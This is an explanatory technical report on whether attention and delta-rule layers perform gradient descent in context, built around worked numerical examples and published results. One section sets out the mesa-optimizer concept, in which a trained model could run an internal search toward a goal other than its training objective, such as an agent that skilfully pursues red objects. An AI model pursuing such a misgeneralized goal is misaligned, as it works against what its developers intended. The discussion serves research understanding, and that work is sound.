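# Gradient descent inside attention, and networks that write weights: does optimizing require an optimizer?

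## What it means to optimize, and what it means to compute the same thing

Engineers train neural networks by optimization. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but some networks can still pick up new tasks from examples in their input. Certain layers compute exactly what one more training step would, although no training program runs inside them. Researchers disagree about whether such a network is itself an optimizer or only the product of one, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they use "optimize" and "the same computation" in more than one sense.

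In a simple case, three programs receive the same two examples, an input of 1 with the answer 2 and an input of 2 with the answer 4, and must predict the answer for a new input of 3. The gradient program starts from the rule "answer = *w* × input" with *w* = 0, measures its error on the examples, moves *w* to 1 to reduce that error, and predicts 3. The attention program multiplies each example's answer by that example's input and by the new input, adds the results (6 + 24 = 30), divides by ten, and also returns 3. The weight-writing program is a network trained beforehand on many such problems. It takes the two examples and, in a single pass, outputs the number 1 as the weight of a second, tiny network, which then returns 3. All three are equally wrong, since the pattern points to 6. Only the gradient program visibly improves anything while it runs, which raises the question of whether it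 is the only optimizer of the three.

### Losses, gradient steps and two loops

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is. For a linear model that predicts *Wx* from an input *x*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, use the squared error over *N* examples:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$$

A gradient step changes the weights against the slope of the loss, scaled by a learning rate η:

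$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

In the small case, the errors at *w* = 0 are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input and adding the results gives −10, so a learning rate of 0.2 moves *w* by (0.2 / 2) × 10 = 1. The loss falls from 5 to 1.25. Further steps would take *w* to 1.5 and then 1.75, approaching 2.

The outer loop is the training that sets a network's permanent weights. It is easy to confuse with the inner loop, which is any updating that happens while the trained network processes one input. The inner loop need not be an explicit loop in the code. Von Oswald and colleagues draw a fresh batch of regression problems for every step of their outer loop, so the network never trains on the same problem twice. Learning a particular problem then consists of running the network on it. This is in-context learning, in which the network improves at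 a task using examples in its input, without changing its permanent weights.

### Attention, fast weights and adapters

Most in-context learning research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each a vector inside the network), and its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the layer this way. From each token's vector $x_t$, three trained matrices produce a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The layer stacks the keys and values so far into matrices $K_t$ and $V_t$ and outputs

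$$y_t = V_t\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_t^{\top} q_t)$$

The product $K_t^{\top} q_t$ gives one score per token, which is high when the token's key resembles the query. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values.

Linear attention drops the softmax, which changes the function a good deal. With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4 and a query of 3, the scores are 3 and 6, the softmax shares are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the output is about 3.9. No query could push the output above 4, because it is a weighted average of the values. Without softmax, the same numbers give 30, which is the attention program's total before it divides by ten.

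Dropping the softmax also lets the brackets move:

$$y_t = V_t(K_t^{\top}q_t) = (V_tK_t^{\top})\,q_t = W_t\,q_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The layer can keep one matrix of fixed size, adding a term to it for every token, instead of a growing list of keys and values. Irie and Gershman call the entries of this matrix fast weights because they change as the input comes in. Slow weights control these changes. They are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and only the outer loop alters them. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s. Using a fixed-size matrix saves computation, but the original linear transformer performs well below the softmax version in practice. Later update rules do better.

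A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Irie and Gershman regard the term as a newer label for the idea behind fast weights. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, far too many for most networks to output one by one. Fast-weight layers avoid this by outputting two vectors and multiplying them to form a matrix. Low-rank adapters, usually known as LoRA, use similar arithmetic. An adapter leaves the original matrix frozen and adds to it the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If the tall matrix has 8 columns and the wide one has 8 rows, they have 65,536 entries in total, 256 times fewer than the full matrix, and a hypernetwork can output that many in one pass.

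### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Most of the safety literature starts from a definition that depends on how a system works internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" (of outputs, policies, plans or the like) for "elements that score high according to some objective function", where that function is "explicitly represented within the system". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described this as defining optimization "in a very mechanistic way". A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is one, because it searches through possible weights for ones with a lower loss.

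On this account, training is the base optimizer. If it "finds a model that is itself an optimizer", that model is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", the counterpart of *meta*), and the objective it uses internally is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even an object that optimizes nothing, such as a brick, has a trivial behavioural objective.

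The distinction matters to safety arguments for two reasons. A system could run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and that search could aim at something other than the training objective. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When moved to mazes with blue doors, it might competently seek out red objects instead. A collection of fixed habits can also fail in new surroundings, but it is less likely to pursue the wrong goal skilfully.

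Why would training produce a searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a rough model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has *P* bits to spend, the environment contains *N* situations that each need a different policy, and a model capable of *x* bits of search at run time costs *f*(*x*) bits to find. Each situation then receives

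$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and training a system to do 10 bits of search uses 600 of that. With 10 situations, a system with only fixed habits gets 100 bits for each, while the searching system gets 50. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 14, so the searching system does better. The authors say their model makes questionable simplifications, but it illustrates that optimization can happen before a system runs or while it runs. The weight-writing program clearly benefited from a lot of optimization before it ran, but we can't tell from its output whether it does any during its single pass.

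Von Oswald and colleagues use the 2019 vocabulary, writing that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". They mean a small network that fits a line to a few points, not an agent with plans. The 2019 definition doesn't require plans, but it does require search and a represented objective, and other researchers have disputed both the definition and its application to this case. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

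### What, how and on what

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs to be described at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's own example was a cash register. It computes addition because shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the goods. Its algorithm could be adding column by column with carrying, or some other method, and its parts could be gears or transistors.

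Neural networks fit the bottom of this scheme awkwardly. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) allows the implementation level to be software. Marr and Poggio's earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, used four levels, with one for mechanisms and another for the hardware that realizes them. This suits networks rather well, because the weights and layers are mechanism and the same weights run on different chips. Machine learning also uses the word "implementation" differently, usually to mean the steps and internal quantities by which a program computes a function, which is mostly Marr's algorithmic level. For simplicity, this report keeps the machine-learning usage and calls Marr's lowest level the machinery.

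Under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour. Two programs could therefore always give the same answers even though only one of them is an optimizer.

This depends heavily on telling algorithms apart, which can be hard. An efficient method for finding the cheapest network of roads that connects a set of towns (a minimum spanning tree) is obviously a different algorithm from trying every possible network, though both give the same answers. But Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation captures the intuitive notion of sameness in general. They consider whether two versions of Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor are different algorithms. Given 21 and 6, one version divides and keeps the remainder, 3, then finds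 that 3 divides 6 and stops. The other subtracts 6 from 21 three times to reach 3, then subtracts 3 from 6. The difference disappears when both are written for a simple machine that stores numbers as rows of tally marks, because division there most naturally becomes repeated subtraction. A 2025 paper with the same main title, which supplies the spanning-tree example, responds by replacing the yes-or-no question with a measure of distance between programs.

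The attention program raises the same problem. As first described, it never computes a *w*. If we move the brackets, it adds 2 × 1 and 4 × 2, divides the total by ten, stores the result, and then multiplies it by 3. The stored number is 1, the same weight that the gradient program arrived at. It looks like a learned parameter, but we got it only by regrouping a sum, and it is not obvious that this should turn a non-optimizer into an optimizer.

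### Three grades of sameness

Claims that one system "does the same as" another also vary in strength. The strongest is that the two return equal outputs on every possible input, and only this should be called computing the "same function". Establishing it takes a proof, since no test covers infinitely many inputs. Two systems that compute the same function may still differ internally. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which compares outputs, from representational similarity, which compares activations inside the network, and notes that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar activations. A trivial example is reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections, which changes the order of the activations but not the outputs.

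A weaker claim is that outputs are close on inputs like those in the system's training data. Suppose the weight-writing program trained only on problems with inputs 1 and 2 and answers exactly on a line through zero. It could have learned a shortcut, which is to divide the sum of the answers by the sum of the inputs and halve the result. For any slope, this gives the same weight as one gradient step on those problems. But if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the answers are 4 and 6, the gradient step gives 2.6 while the shortcut gives 1. Real models show similar gaps. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Testing it only on lists of 30 would have suggested that it could count.

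A similar score is the weakest kind of match between two systems. If the true answer is 6, predictions of 5 and 7 have the same squared error but differ by 2. Two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 items right can disagree on as many as 20. Matching scores are easy to obtain, and papers on in-context learning often lead with them, but they don't show whether two systems agree on any particular case, let alone how either one works.

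The attention program meets the strictest of these standards. For any two examples and any new input, it returns the same output as the gradient program does after one step from *w* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

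## Attention and delta-rule layers that equal gradient steps

The proof holds for inputs with any number of entries. The example here uses two entries because, unlike single numbers, such inputs can overlap without being multiples of each other, and that overlap causes most of the differences between the methods below. The first example is the input $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with target 2, and the second is $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with target 4. The new input, or query, is $q = (1, 2)$. A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w \cdot x$, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The weights (2, 2) fit both examples exactly and predict 6 for the query. The step size is 0.5 throughout.

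### A gradient step from zero, written as attention

If we sum the earlier squared-error loss over the examples instead of averaging it, its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

(With two examples, a step of 0.5 on the sum is the same as a learning rate of 1 on the average.) At $w = 0$ every prediction is zero, so each error is just the target with its sign flipped. One step of size η therefore gives

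$$w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w\cdot q = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot q)$$

The formula on the right is linear attention, with the inputs as keys and the targets as values. The gradient route computes 0.5 × (2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (1, 1)) and gets weights of (3, 2), which predict 3 + 4 = 7. The attention route scores each example against the query, getting 1 and 3, and computes 0.5 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 3) = 7 without forming any weights. The algebra doesn't depend on these particular numbers, so the two routes compute the same function.

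Mathematicians knew a more general version long before transformers existed. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964 on the perceptron, an early single-layer network. They show that any linear layer that gradient descent has trained computes the same function as its initial weights plus attention over its whole training history:

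$$Wq = W_0\,q + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t\cdot q)$$

Here $x_t$ is an input the layer received during training, and $e_t$ is the error signal for that input, which is the learning rate times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

This applies both to a line fitted to two points and to a linear layer in an image classifier after a million steps. Training still differs from looking things up, because the error signals depend on the weights at the time and getting them requires running the training. In the running example, the weights (3, 2) overshoot both targets by 1, and a second gradient step adds two more stored values of −0.5. Attention over all four entries gives 7 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 5, which is the model's prediction after two steps. Computing the last two values requires first evaluating the one-step model. The first step from zero needs no such evaluation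 because its errors are the targets, which the input already contains.

### Proposition 1 and what it needs

Von Oswald and colleagues turned the identity into explicit weights for an attention layer. Their Proposition 1 puts each example's input and target side by side in one token. The running example becomes the tokens (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 4), with the query as (1, 2, 0). The last entry is the target slot, which starts at zero for the query because the answer is unknown. The layer's matrices are

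$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $W_0$ holds the linear model's initial weights, and $P$ scales the output before the layer adds it to the token. The key and query matrices keep the input and blank out the target. With $W_0 = 0$, the value matrix keeps only the target, with its sign flipped. The layer then changes every token in the same way:

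$$(x_j,\; y_j)\;\leftarrow\;(x_j,\; y_j - \Delta W x_j)$$

where $\Delta W$ is the weight change from one gradient step. The query's slot moves from 0 to 0.5 × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 3) = −7, and a final sign flip gives the prediction of 7. The examples' slots change too, from 2 to −1 and from 4 to −1. These are the targets minus the new model's predictions of 3 and 5, or in other words what the step left unexplained.

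So the layer changes the data and leaves the model implicit. A second layer with the same matrices can use the residuals as new targets. It adds 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 1 × 3) = 2 to the query's slot, giving a prediction of 5, the same as two gradient steps. Stacking *K* layers gives *K* steps. The choice of matrices isn't unique, since only the products of $P$ with $W_V$ and of $W_K$ with $W_Q$ affect the output. If one product doubles and the other halves, the function stays the same.

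The match holds only without softmax. With softmax, attention would output 3.76 here instead of 7. Rescaling the output can't fix the mismatch, because doubling the query doubles the gradient model's prediction to 14 but raises the softmax output only to 3.96.

Von Oswald and colleagues suggest a partial fix with two softmax heads. For small scores, $e^s$ is roughly $1 + s$, and subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels the 1. Their argument assumes that the softmax denominator has little effect. In the running example it has a large effect, because normalizing in effect subtracts the average score from each score. The difference between the heads is then proportional to 2 × (1 − 2) + 4 × (3 − 2) = 2, where linear attention has 14. The fix should work better when inputs scatter evenly around zero, which keeps the average score small. Von Oswald and colleagues did draw their inputs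 that way, from between −1 and 1.

The input and its target also have to share a token, because linear attention multiplies each token's value by the same token's key. If they arrive in separate tokens, as a word and the next word do in ordinary text, then with the matrices above the target token has a key of zero and the input token has a value of zero, so the output is 0 for every query. Other matrices wouldn't help, because the sum contains products of $x_1$ with itself and of $y_1$ with itself, but never of $y_1$ with $x_1$. An earlier layer can solve the problem by copying each target into its input's token. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights for such a layer, which finds the neighbouring token by its position label.

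Nonzero starting weights cause a subtler problem. Starting from (0, 1), one gradient step leads to (2.5, 2.5) and a prediction of 7.5. The value matrix contains $W_0$, so it can subtract the initial model's predictions from the targets. But the query's slot now starts at −2, the initial prediction with its sign flipped, and in an ordinary attention layer the query token also serves as a key and a value. It adds 10 to its own slot, and the prediction comes out as −2.5 instead of 7.5. Excluding the query token from the keys and values avoids this. Starting from weights near zero also avoids it, because the query token then contributes almost nothing, but this only works for a single layer, since the query's slot is no longer zero after that.

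Proposition 1 says that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is an empirical matter, which the next section takes up.

### Fast weights and the delta rule

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, tell the history of fast weights, with the caveat that Schmidhuber is a co-author and the history puts his own work at its centre. In the early 1980s von der Malsburg and Feldman had described connections that change quickly with the input. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut studied a network with two sets of weights that learned at different rates. Schmidhuber's papers of 1991 and 1992 added a slow network that *learns*, by gradient descent, how to change the weights of a fast one. For each input $x_t$, one version computes

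$$a_t = W_a x_t,\quad b_t = W_b x_t,\qquad W_t = \sigma\left(W_{t-1} + a_t b_t^{\top}\right),\qquad y_t = W_t x_t$$

where σ is an activation function and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are slow weights. If we drop σ, give the last step its own query and rename $a$ and $b$ as value and key, this is linear attention without normalization. The match is plain from the equations, so it doesn't rest on anyone's account of who came first.

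Schlag and colleagues used the connection to find a weakness. The memory can recall a value cleanly only if its key is orthogonal to all the others, meaning that their dot products are zero. At most *d* keys with *d* entries can be orthogonal to one another. Once a sequence has more than *d* tokens, some keys must overlap, and reading one value brings in parts of others, which a memory that only adds cannot remove. The keys in the running example, (1, 0) and (1, 1), already overlap, with a dot product of 1. Querying the additive memory (3, 2) with the first key therefore returns 3 instead of the stored target, 2.

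Their remedy was a rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. To keep the memory distinct from the permanent weights, write it as $S$. The squared error on the current key and value, and its gradient, are

$$\ell_t(S) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla \ell_t(S) = (S k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

One gradient step of size $\beta_t$ gives the delta rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

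The slow network also outputs the step size, a value between 0 and 1 for each token, so it learns how strongly to write as well as what to write.

In the running example the memory starts at (0, 0) and predicts 0 for the first input, an error of 2. The update adds 0.5 × 2 × (1, 0), giving (1, 0). For the second input this memory predicts 1 against a target of 4, so the error is 3 and the update adds 0.5 × 3 × (1, 1). The memory ends at (2.5, 1.5) and predicts 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 for the query. Linear attention would have written the full target of 4 for the second example, without subtracting the 1 that the memory already predicted.

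The order of the examples now matters. If the second example comes first, the memory moves to (2, 2), which also fits the remaining example, so the next error is zero and the prediction is 6. Linear attention gives 7 in either order. Both differences come from the overlap between keys. If the keys were orthogonal with length 1, and the step size were 1, no write would disturb the others, and the additive rule, the delta rule and an exact fit would all produce the same memory.

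A delta-rule write doesn't always lower the total error. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) prove that a small enough step reduces the loss on the current pair, but they note that this doesn't guarantee a lower sum over all pairs. The step multiplies the current error by $1 - \beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$. For the second input in the example, whose squared length is 2, a step size of 0.5 makes this factor 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so one write removes the error. With a step size of 1.5, the factor would be −2, and the error would double and change sign. Recent layers limit the step size to between 0 and 1 and scale keys to length one, which keeps the factor between 0 and 1, so the error on the current pair can't grow or change sign.

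Schlag and colleagues derived the same rule without mentioning a loss. In their description, the layer looks up the old value for the key, blends it with the new one, removes the old value and writes the blend. In the second example, the old value is 1, the new value is 4 and the blend is 2.5. Replacing 1 with 2.5 adds 1.5 × (1, 1), the same update as before. The same code can be described as editing a table or as stochastic gradient descent.

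*Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) compared models of 44 million parameters on a standard corpus of Wikipedia text, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The softmax transformer scored 34.1 and the additive linear transformer scored 38.3. DeltaNet, which replaces the linear transformer's additive rule with the delta rule, scored 35.2. The delta rule corrects for what the memory already predicts, and it closed about three quarters of the gap between the linear and softmax transformers.

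### Reading a loss off an update rule

If the delta rule descends the squared error, what does plain linear attention descend? Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, give the answer as a dot-product loss:

$$\ell_t(S) = -\langle S k_t, v_t\rangle, \qquad \nabla \ell_t(S) = -\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

This loss keeps falling as the memory's output grows in the direction of the value, so it has no minimum. Because the loss is linear in $S$, its gradient doesn't depend on $S$, and each step adds $\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$ regardless of what the memory already holds. Writing the second example three times into an empty additive memory makes its prediction for that input 4, then 8, then 12. Under the delta rule, the prediction reaches 4 on the first write and stays there. Yang and colleagues offer this difference as an intuitive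 reason why linear attention is worse at retrieving information from its context.

Linear attention can be derived as gradient descent on two different losses. We derived it as one batch step on the squared error, starting from zero weights, and Yang and colleagues derive it as a series of steps on the dot-product loss. At each new token, the batch derivation starts again from zero weights with one more example, while the serial derivation keeps the layer's memory and takes another step. On a fresh sequence, both always give the same output, which is 7 in the running example, so no experiment on the layer's outputs could show which objective it optimizes.

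DeltaNet discards old associations too slowly, because it keeps each one until a new key overlaps with it. *Gated DeltaNet*, a layer from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), shrinks the whole memory by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each write. *FG2-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the update rules for all three layers. The table gives them in this section's notation, with the loss behind each write.

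| Layer | Loss behind the write | Update | Prediction in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-\langle S k_t, v_t\rangle$ | $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$ (usually with $\beta_t = 1$) | 7 |
| DeltaNet | $\frac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$ | $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^{\top}$ | 5.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\frac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, with the step taken from $\alpha_t S_{t-1}$ | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^{\top}$ | 5.55 if $\alpha_t = 0.9$ |

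Zhang and colleagues show that adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert S\rVert^2$ to the squared error produces a write that also shrinks the memory. This differs slightly from Gated DeltaNet, because a single step on the penalized loss measures the error before shrinking the memory, while Gated DeltaNet measures it afterwards. With the same 10% decay, the penalized step predicts 5.4 in the running example, and Gated DeltaNet predicts 5.55. Claims that a layer "is" gradient descent on some loss often omit differences of this size. Matching Gated DeltaNet exactly requires two gradient steps per token, first on the penalty alone and then on the squared error.

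### From one step to a full solution

Wang and colleagues (2025) make this interpretation of layers systematic with their test-time regression framework. *One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) describes the memory in this framework as a regression model, each key-value pair as a training example, and the query as a test input. Layers differ in how they fit the model. Linear attention takes a batch gradient step from zero, DeltaNet takes an online step on the latest pair, and the gated layers decay the memory before taking their step.

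This suggests an obvious next move, which is to solve the regression outright. The exact fit depends on two summaries of the examples. One is $b = \sum_i y_i x_i$, which is (6, 4) in the running example, and the other is

$$A = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

which records how the inputs overlap. Solving $Aw = b$ gives the weights (2, 2) and the prediction 6. Linear attention keeps $b$ and throws $A$ away, which amounts to assuming that the inputs don't overlap.

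MesaNet, a later layer developed by von Oswald and others, solves the least-squares problem over all tokens so far to high accuracy, and does so again at each token, according to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) in *OSDN*. Song and Chen say it uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that computes its own step lengths and directions. On the running example, the first iteration moves in the same direction as the batch step but takes a shorter step, to about (2.29, 1.53), which predicts 5.35. The second reaches (2, 2). The optimization is explicit in this layer, which repeatedly improves a candidate answer against a fixed criterion, so we don't need to rearrange brackets to find it. Song and Chen note a practical drawback, that such layers need more complicated parallel algorithms.

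Researchers use the regression to design new layers, which is one reason to treat it as more than a way of talking about the more efficient ones. Ordinary optimizers such as Adam give each weight its own effective learning rate, whereas DeltaNet uses a single step size for the whole write. Sun and colleagues gave each entry of the key its own step size. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model averaged 53.95% on seven language benchmarks, against 53.19% for the best earlier layer they tested. The gain is small and they trained each model only once, so I wouldn't rely much on it.

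Zhou and colleagues have better evidence for the regression reading. They reasoned that a single step size works badly when some keys recur often and others rarely, so they adjusted the step size for each entry as the input comes in. If that reading is right, this should mainly help a model recall associations from its context. At 340 million parameters, recall improved by 32% over DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion, a measure of the error that remains when a prompt repeats an association fell from 0.432 to 0.265, while perplexity and general benchmarks stayed about level.

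The adjustments in their method depend on the keys and step sizes but not on the values or the contents of the memory, which is odd for an optimizer. They can do so because a write removes a fraction $\beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$ of its error whatever the target is. In the running example, the second write would have removed all of its error even if the target had been 400. The program can therefore compute every adjustment for a passage before it computes any prediction errors.

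### The same outputs in parallel

As written, the delta rule is serial. Each update needs the memory from the previous update, so a passage of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 dependent updates. This made the original DeltaNet slow to train, because graphics processors are fastest when they can do many multiplications at once. Linear attention avoids this problem because all the products $v_i k_i^{\top}$ are available from the start.

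Yang and colleagues found a way round it. Every delta-rule update adds some vector times the current key, so the memory always has the form $\sum_i u_i k_i^{\top}$. Substituting this into the rule removes the memory from the calculation:

$$u_t = \beta_t\left(v_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i\cdot k_t)\right), \qquad S_t\,q = \sum_{i\le t} u_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

The formula on the right is again linear attention, with $u_i$ in place of the values. In the running example, $u_1$ = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and $u_2$ = 0.5 × (4 − 1 × 1) = 1.5. This gives the same output as before, 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5.5, without using the weights (2.5, 1.5).

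Each $u_t$ still depends on the earlier ones, but only through dot products between keys, which a processor can compute all at once. This leaves a set of linear equations in triangular form, where the first has one unknown, the second has two, and so on. In the example, they are $u_1 = 1$ and $0.5u_1 + u_2 = 2$. Solving them for a whole passage would take too much computation, since the number of key pairs grows with the square of its length. Yang and colleagues therefore split the passage into chunks and handle each with matrix operations. Only the finished memory passes from one chunk to the next, where a further term subtracts what that memory already predicts. With chunks of 64 tokens, a typical size for such methods, a passage of 4,096 tokens needs 64 stages that must run in order.

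In exact arithmetic, the serial and chunked versions return the same outputs for every input, though on a real processor rounding in a different order can change the last digits. Most people would still call them different algorithms, because the serial version computes 64 successive memories per chunk and the chunked version computes only the last. A trained model may well use both, reading a long prompt in chunks and then generating its reply one token at a time. If an optimizer had to perform an actual sequence of weight updates, the same layer would qualify while generating the reply, but much less clearly while reading the prompt.

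The chunked version still keeps part of what looks like learning, though. Each $u_t$ is a step size times an error, the difference between a target and what the earlier examples predict for it. Linear attention has no such error in either form. I think this difference is more useful than whether the code contains a loop, because it remains when the algorithm changes.

Hardware also influences which rules people use. The most direct way to give each key entry its own step size is to scale one of the two copies of $k_t$ in the erasing term $k_t k_t^{\top}$. Sun and colleagues rejected this because the fast algorithm behind the existing gated layers works only when the two copies match, so they scaled both by the square root of the step size instead. The result can still be read as gradient descent with separate learning rates, but the rates are linked in a particular pattern, which they chose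 because existing code could run it.

### Delta-rule layers in language models

Yang and colleagues used the chunked algorithm to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It predicted text better than Mamba and GLA, two other designs with fixed-size memories. Hybrids that mixed DeltaNet layers with some softmax attention did better still and beat the ordinary transformers in the comparison. *Gated Delta Networks* later reported consistent improvements over DeltaNet and Mamba2.

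Developers have since put such layers into released models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025. Kimi Linear's layer, Kimi Delta Attention, extends Gated DeltaNet by giving each entry of the key its own decay rate. Hybrids of delta-rule and full-attention layers remain common. Sun and colleagues, following earlier designs, use three delta-rule layers for every full-attention layer. In such a model, the equivalence with gradient steps holds exactly for each delta-rule memory, given its keys and values, but doesn't extend to the whole network.

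The regression inside these models also differs from the running example in where its inputs and targets come from. The slow weights produce both, as keys and values, and the outer loop trains those weights to predict the next token without scoring the memory's own loss. A value is a "target" only in the sense that the update rule uses it as one.

The pairing of keys with values is also a design choice. DeltaNet pairs each token's key with the same token's value, while Zhang and colleagues argue that a model meant to predict what comes next should pair the previous token's key with the current value. Both options use only past information, but the memory learns a different mapping in each. In practice the difference is less sharp, because gated layers usually mix each token with its last few neighbours before forming keys and values. Song and Chen replaced that fixed mixing with attention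 over a four-token window and found that successive pairs became more alike. When two successive pairs are nearly the same, the layer in effect takes two gradient steps on one example, although its update rule still specifies one step per token.

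## What trained transformers do with examples in their input

Proposition 1 uses hand-picked weights, but training starts from random weights and could end at any others that give a low loss. Early experiments on what training produces mostly used tiny transformers and regression problems, because researchers can calculate exactly what gradient descent would do in those cases.

### One linear layer

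Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on problems that each consisted of ten examples followed by a query. Each example paired a ten-entry input with a single number as its target. The targets contained no noise, so ten examples were normally just enough to determine the answer. For comparison, they searched for the learning rate at which a single gradient step from zero weights did best on average over 10,000 problems.

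On another 10,000 problems, the layer and the gradient step had the same average error. Very different methods can have the same average error, so the researchers also compared individual predictions and sensitivities. A sensitivity is how much a prediction changes when one entry of the query changes. For a linear model, the sensitivities are the weights. In the last section's running example, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), targets 2 and 4, and the query (1, 2), the attention layer outputs 7 without storing any weights, but changing each entry of the query in turn shows that it behaves like a model with weights (3, 2). The trained layer and the gradient step agreed almost perfectly on both predictions and sensitivities.

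They then tested more strictly whether the trained weights differed from the hand-built ones. After correcting one scale factor, they averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged network had the same loss as each of the two originals, whereas averaging unrelated networks usually gives a bad one. The trained matrices also visibly had the pattern that Proposition 1 prescribes.

They also tested the layer on larger inputs than it had met in training. Doubling the inputs quadruples the curvature of the loss, so a learning rate tuned for the original range becomes far too large. Gradient descent's error rose sharply, and the layer's error rose with it. This shared failure is better evidence than a shared success would be, because an exact solver would have handled the larger inputs. Finally, they applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. With unscaled updates,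 both it and gradient descent diverged quickly. When they scaled each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps.

All this makes a strong case that the trained layer computes very nearly the same function as a gradient step. It is much weaker evidence that training discovered gradient descent, because a single linear layer can do hardly anything else. Its output is a sum of products, and the useful ones multiply an example's target by its input and by the query:

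$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\, x_i^{\top} M q$$

Here *M* is a matrix that is learned in training and then held fixed. In these problems every input entry has the same distribution, and positive values are as likely as negative ones. Treating entries differently or mixing them therefore doesn't help, so the best *M* is the identity matrix times a number. That number is the learning rate, and it is the only value left to learn.

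Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, turned this into a theorem for normally distributed inputs and noisy targets. Their proof goes through ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights and gives the best possible predictions for data of this kind. They show that the layer's training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge solution $\hat w$. The layer can't reach that solution, because doing so means inverting a matrix built from the inputs, and the layer only multiplies and adds. The closest it can get is $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, with

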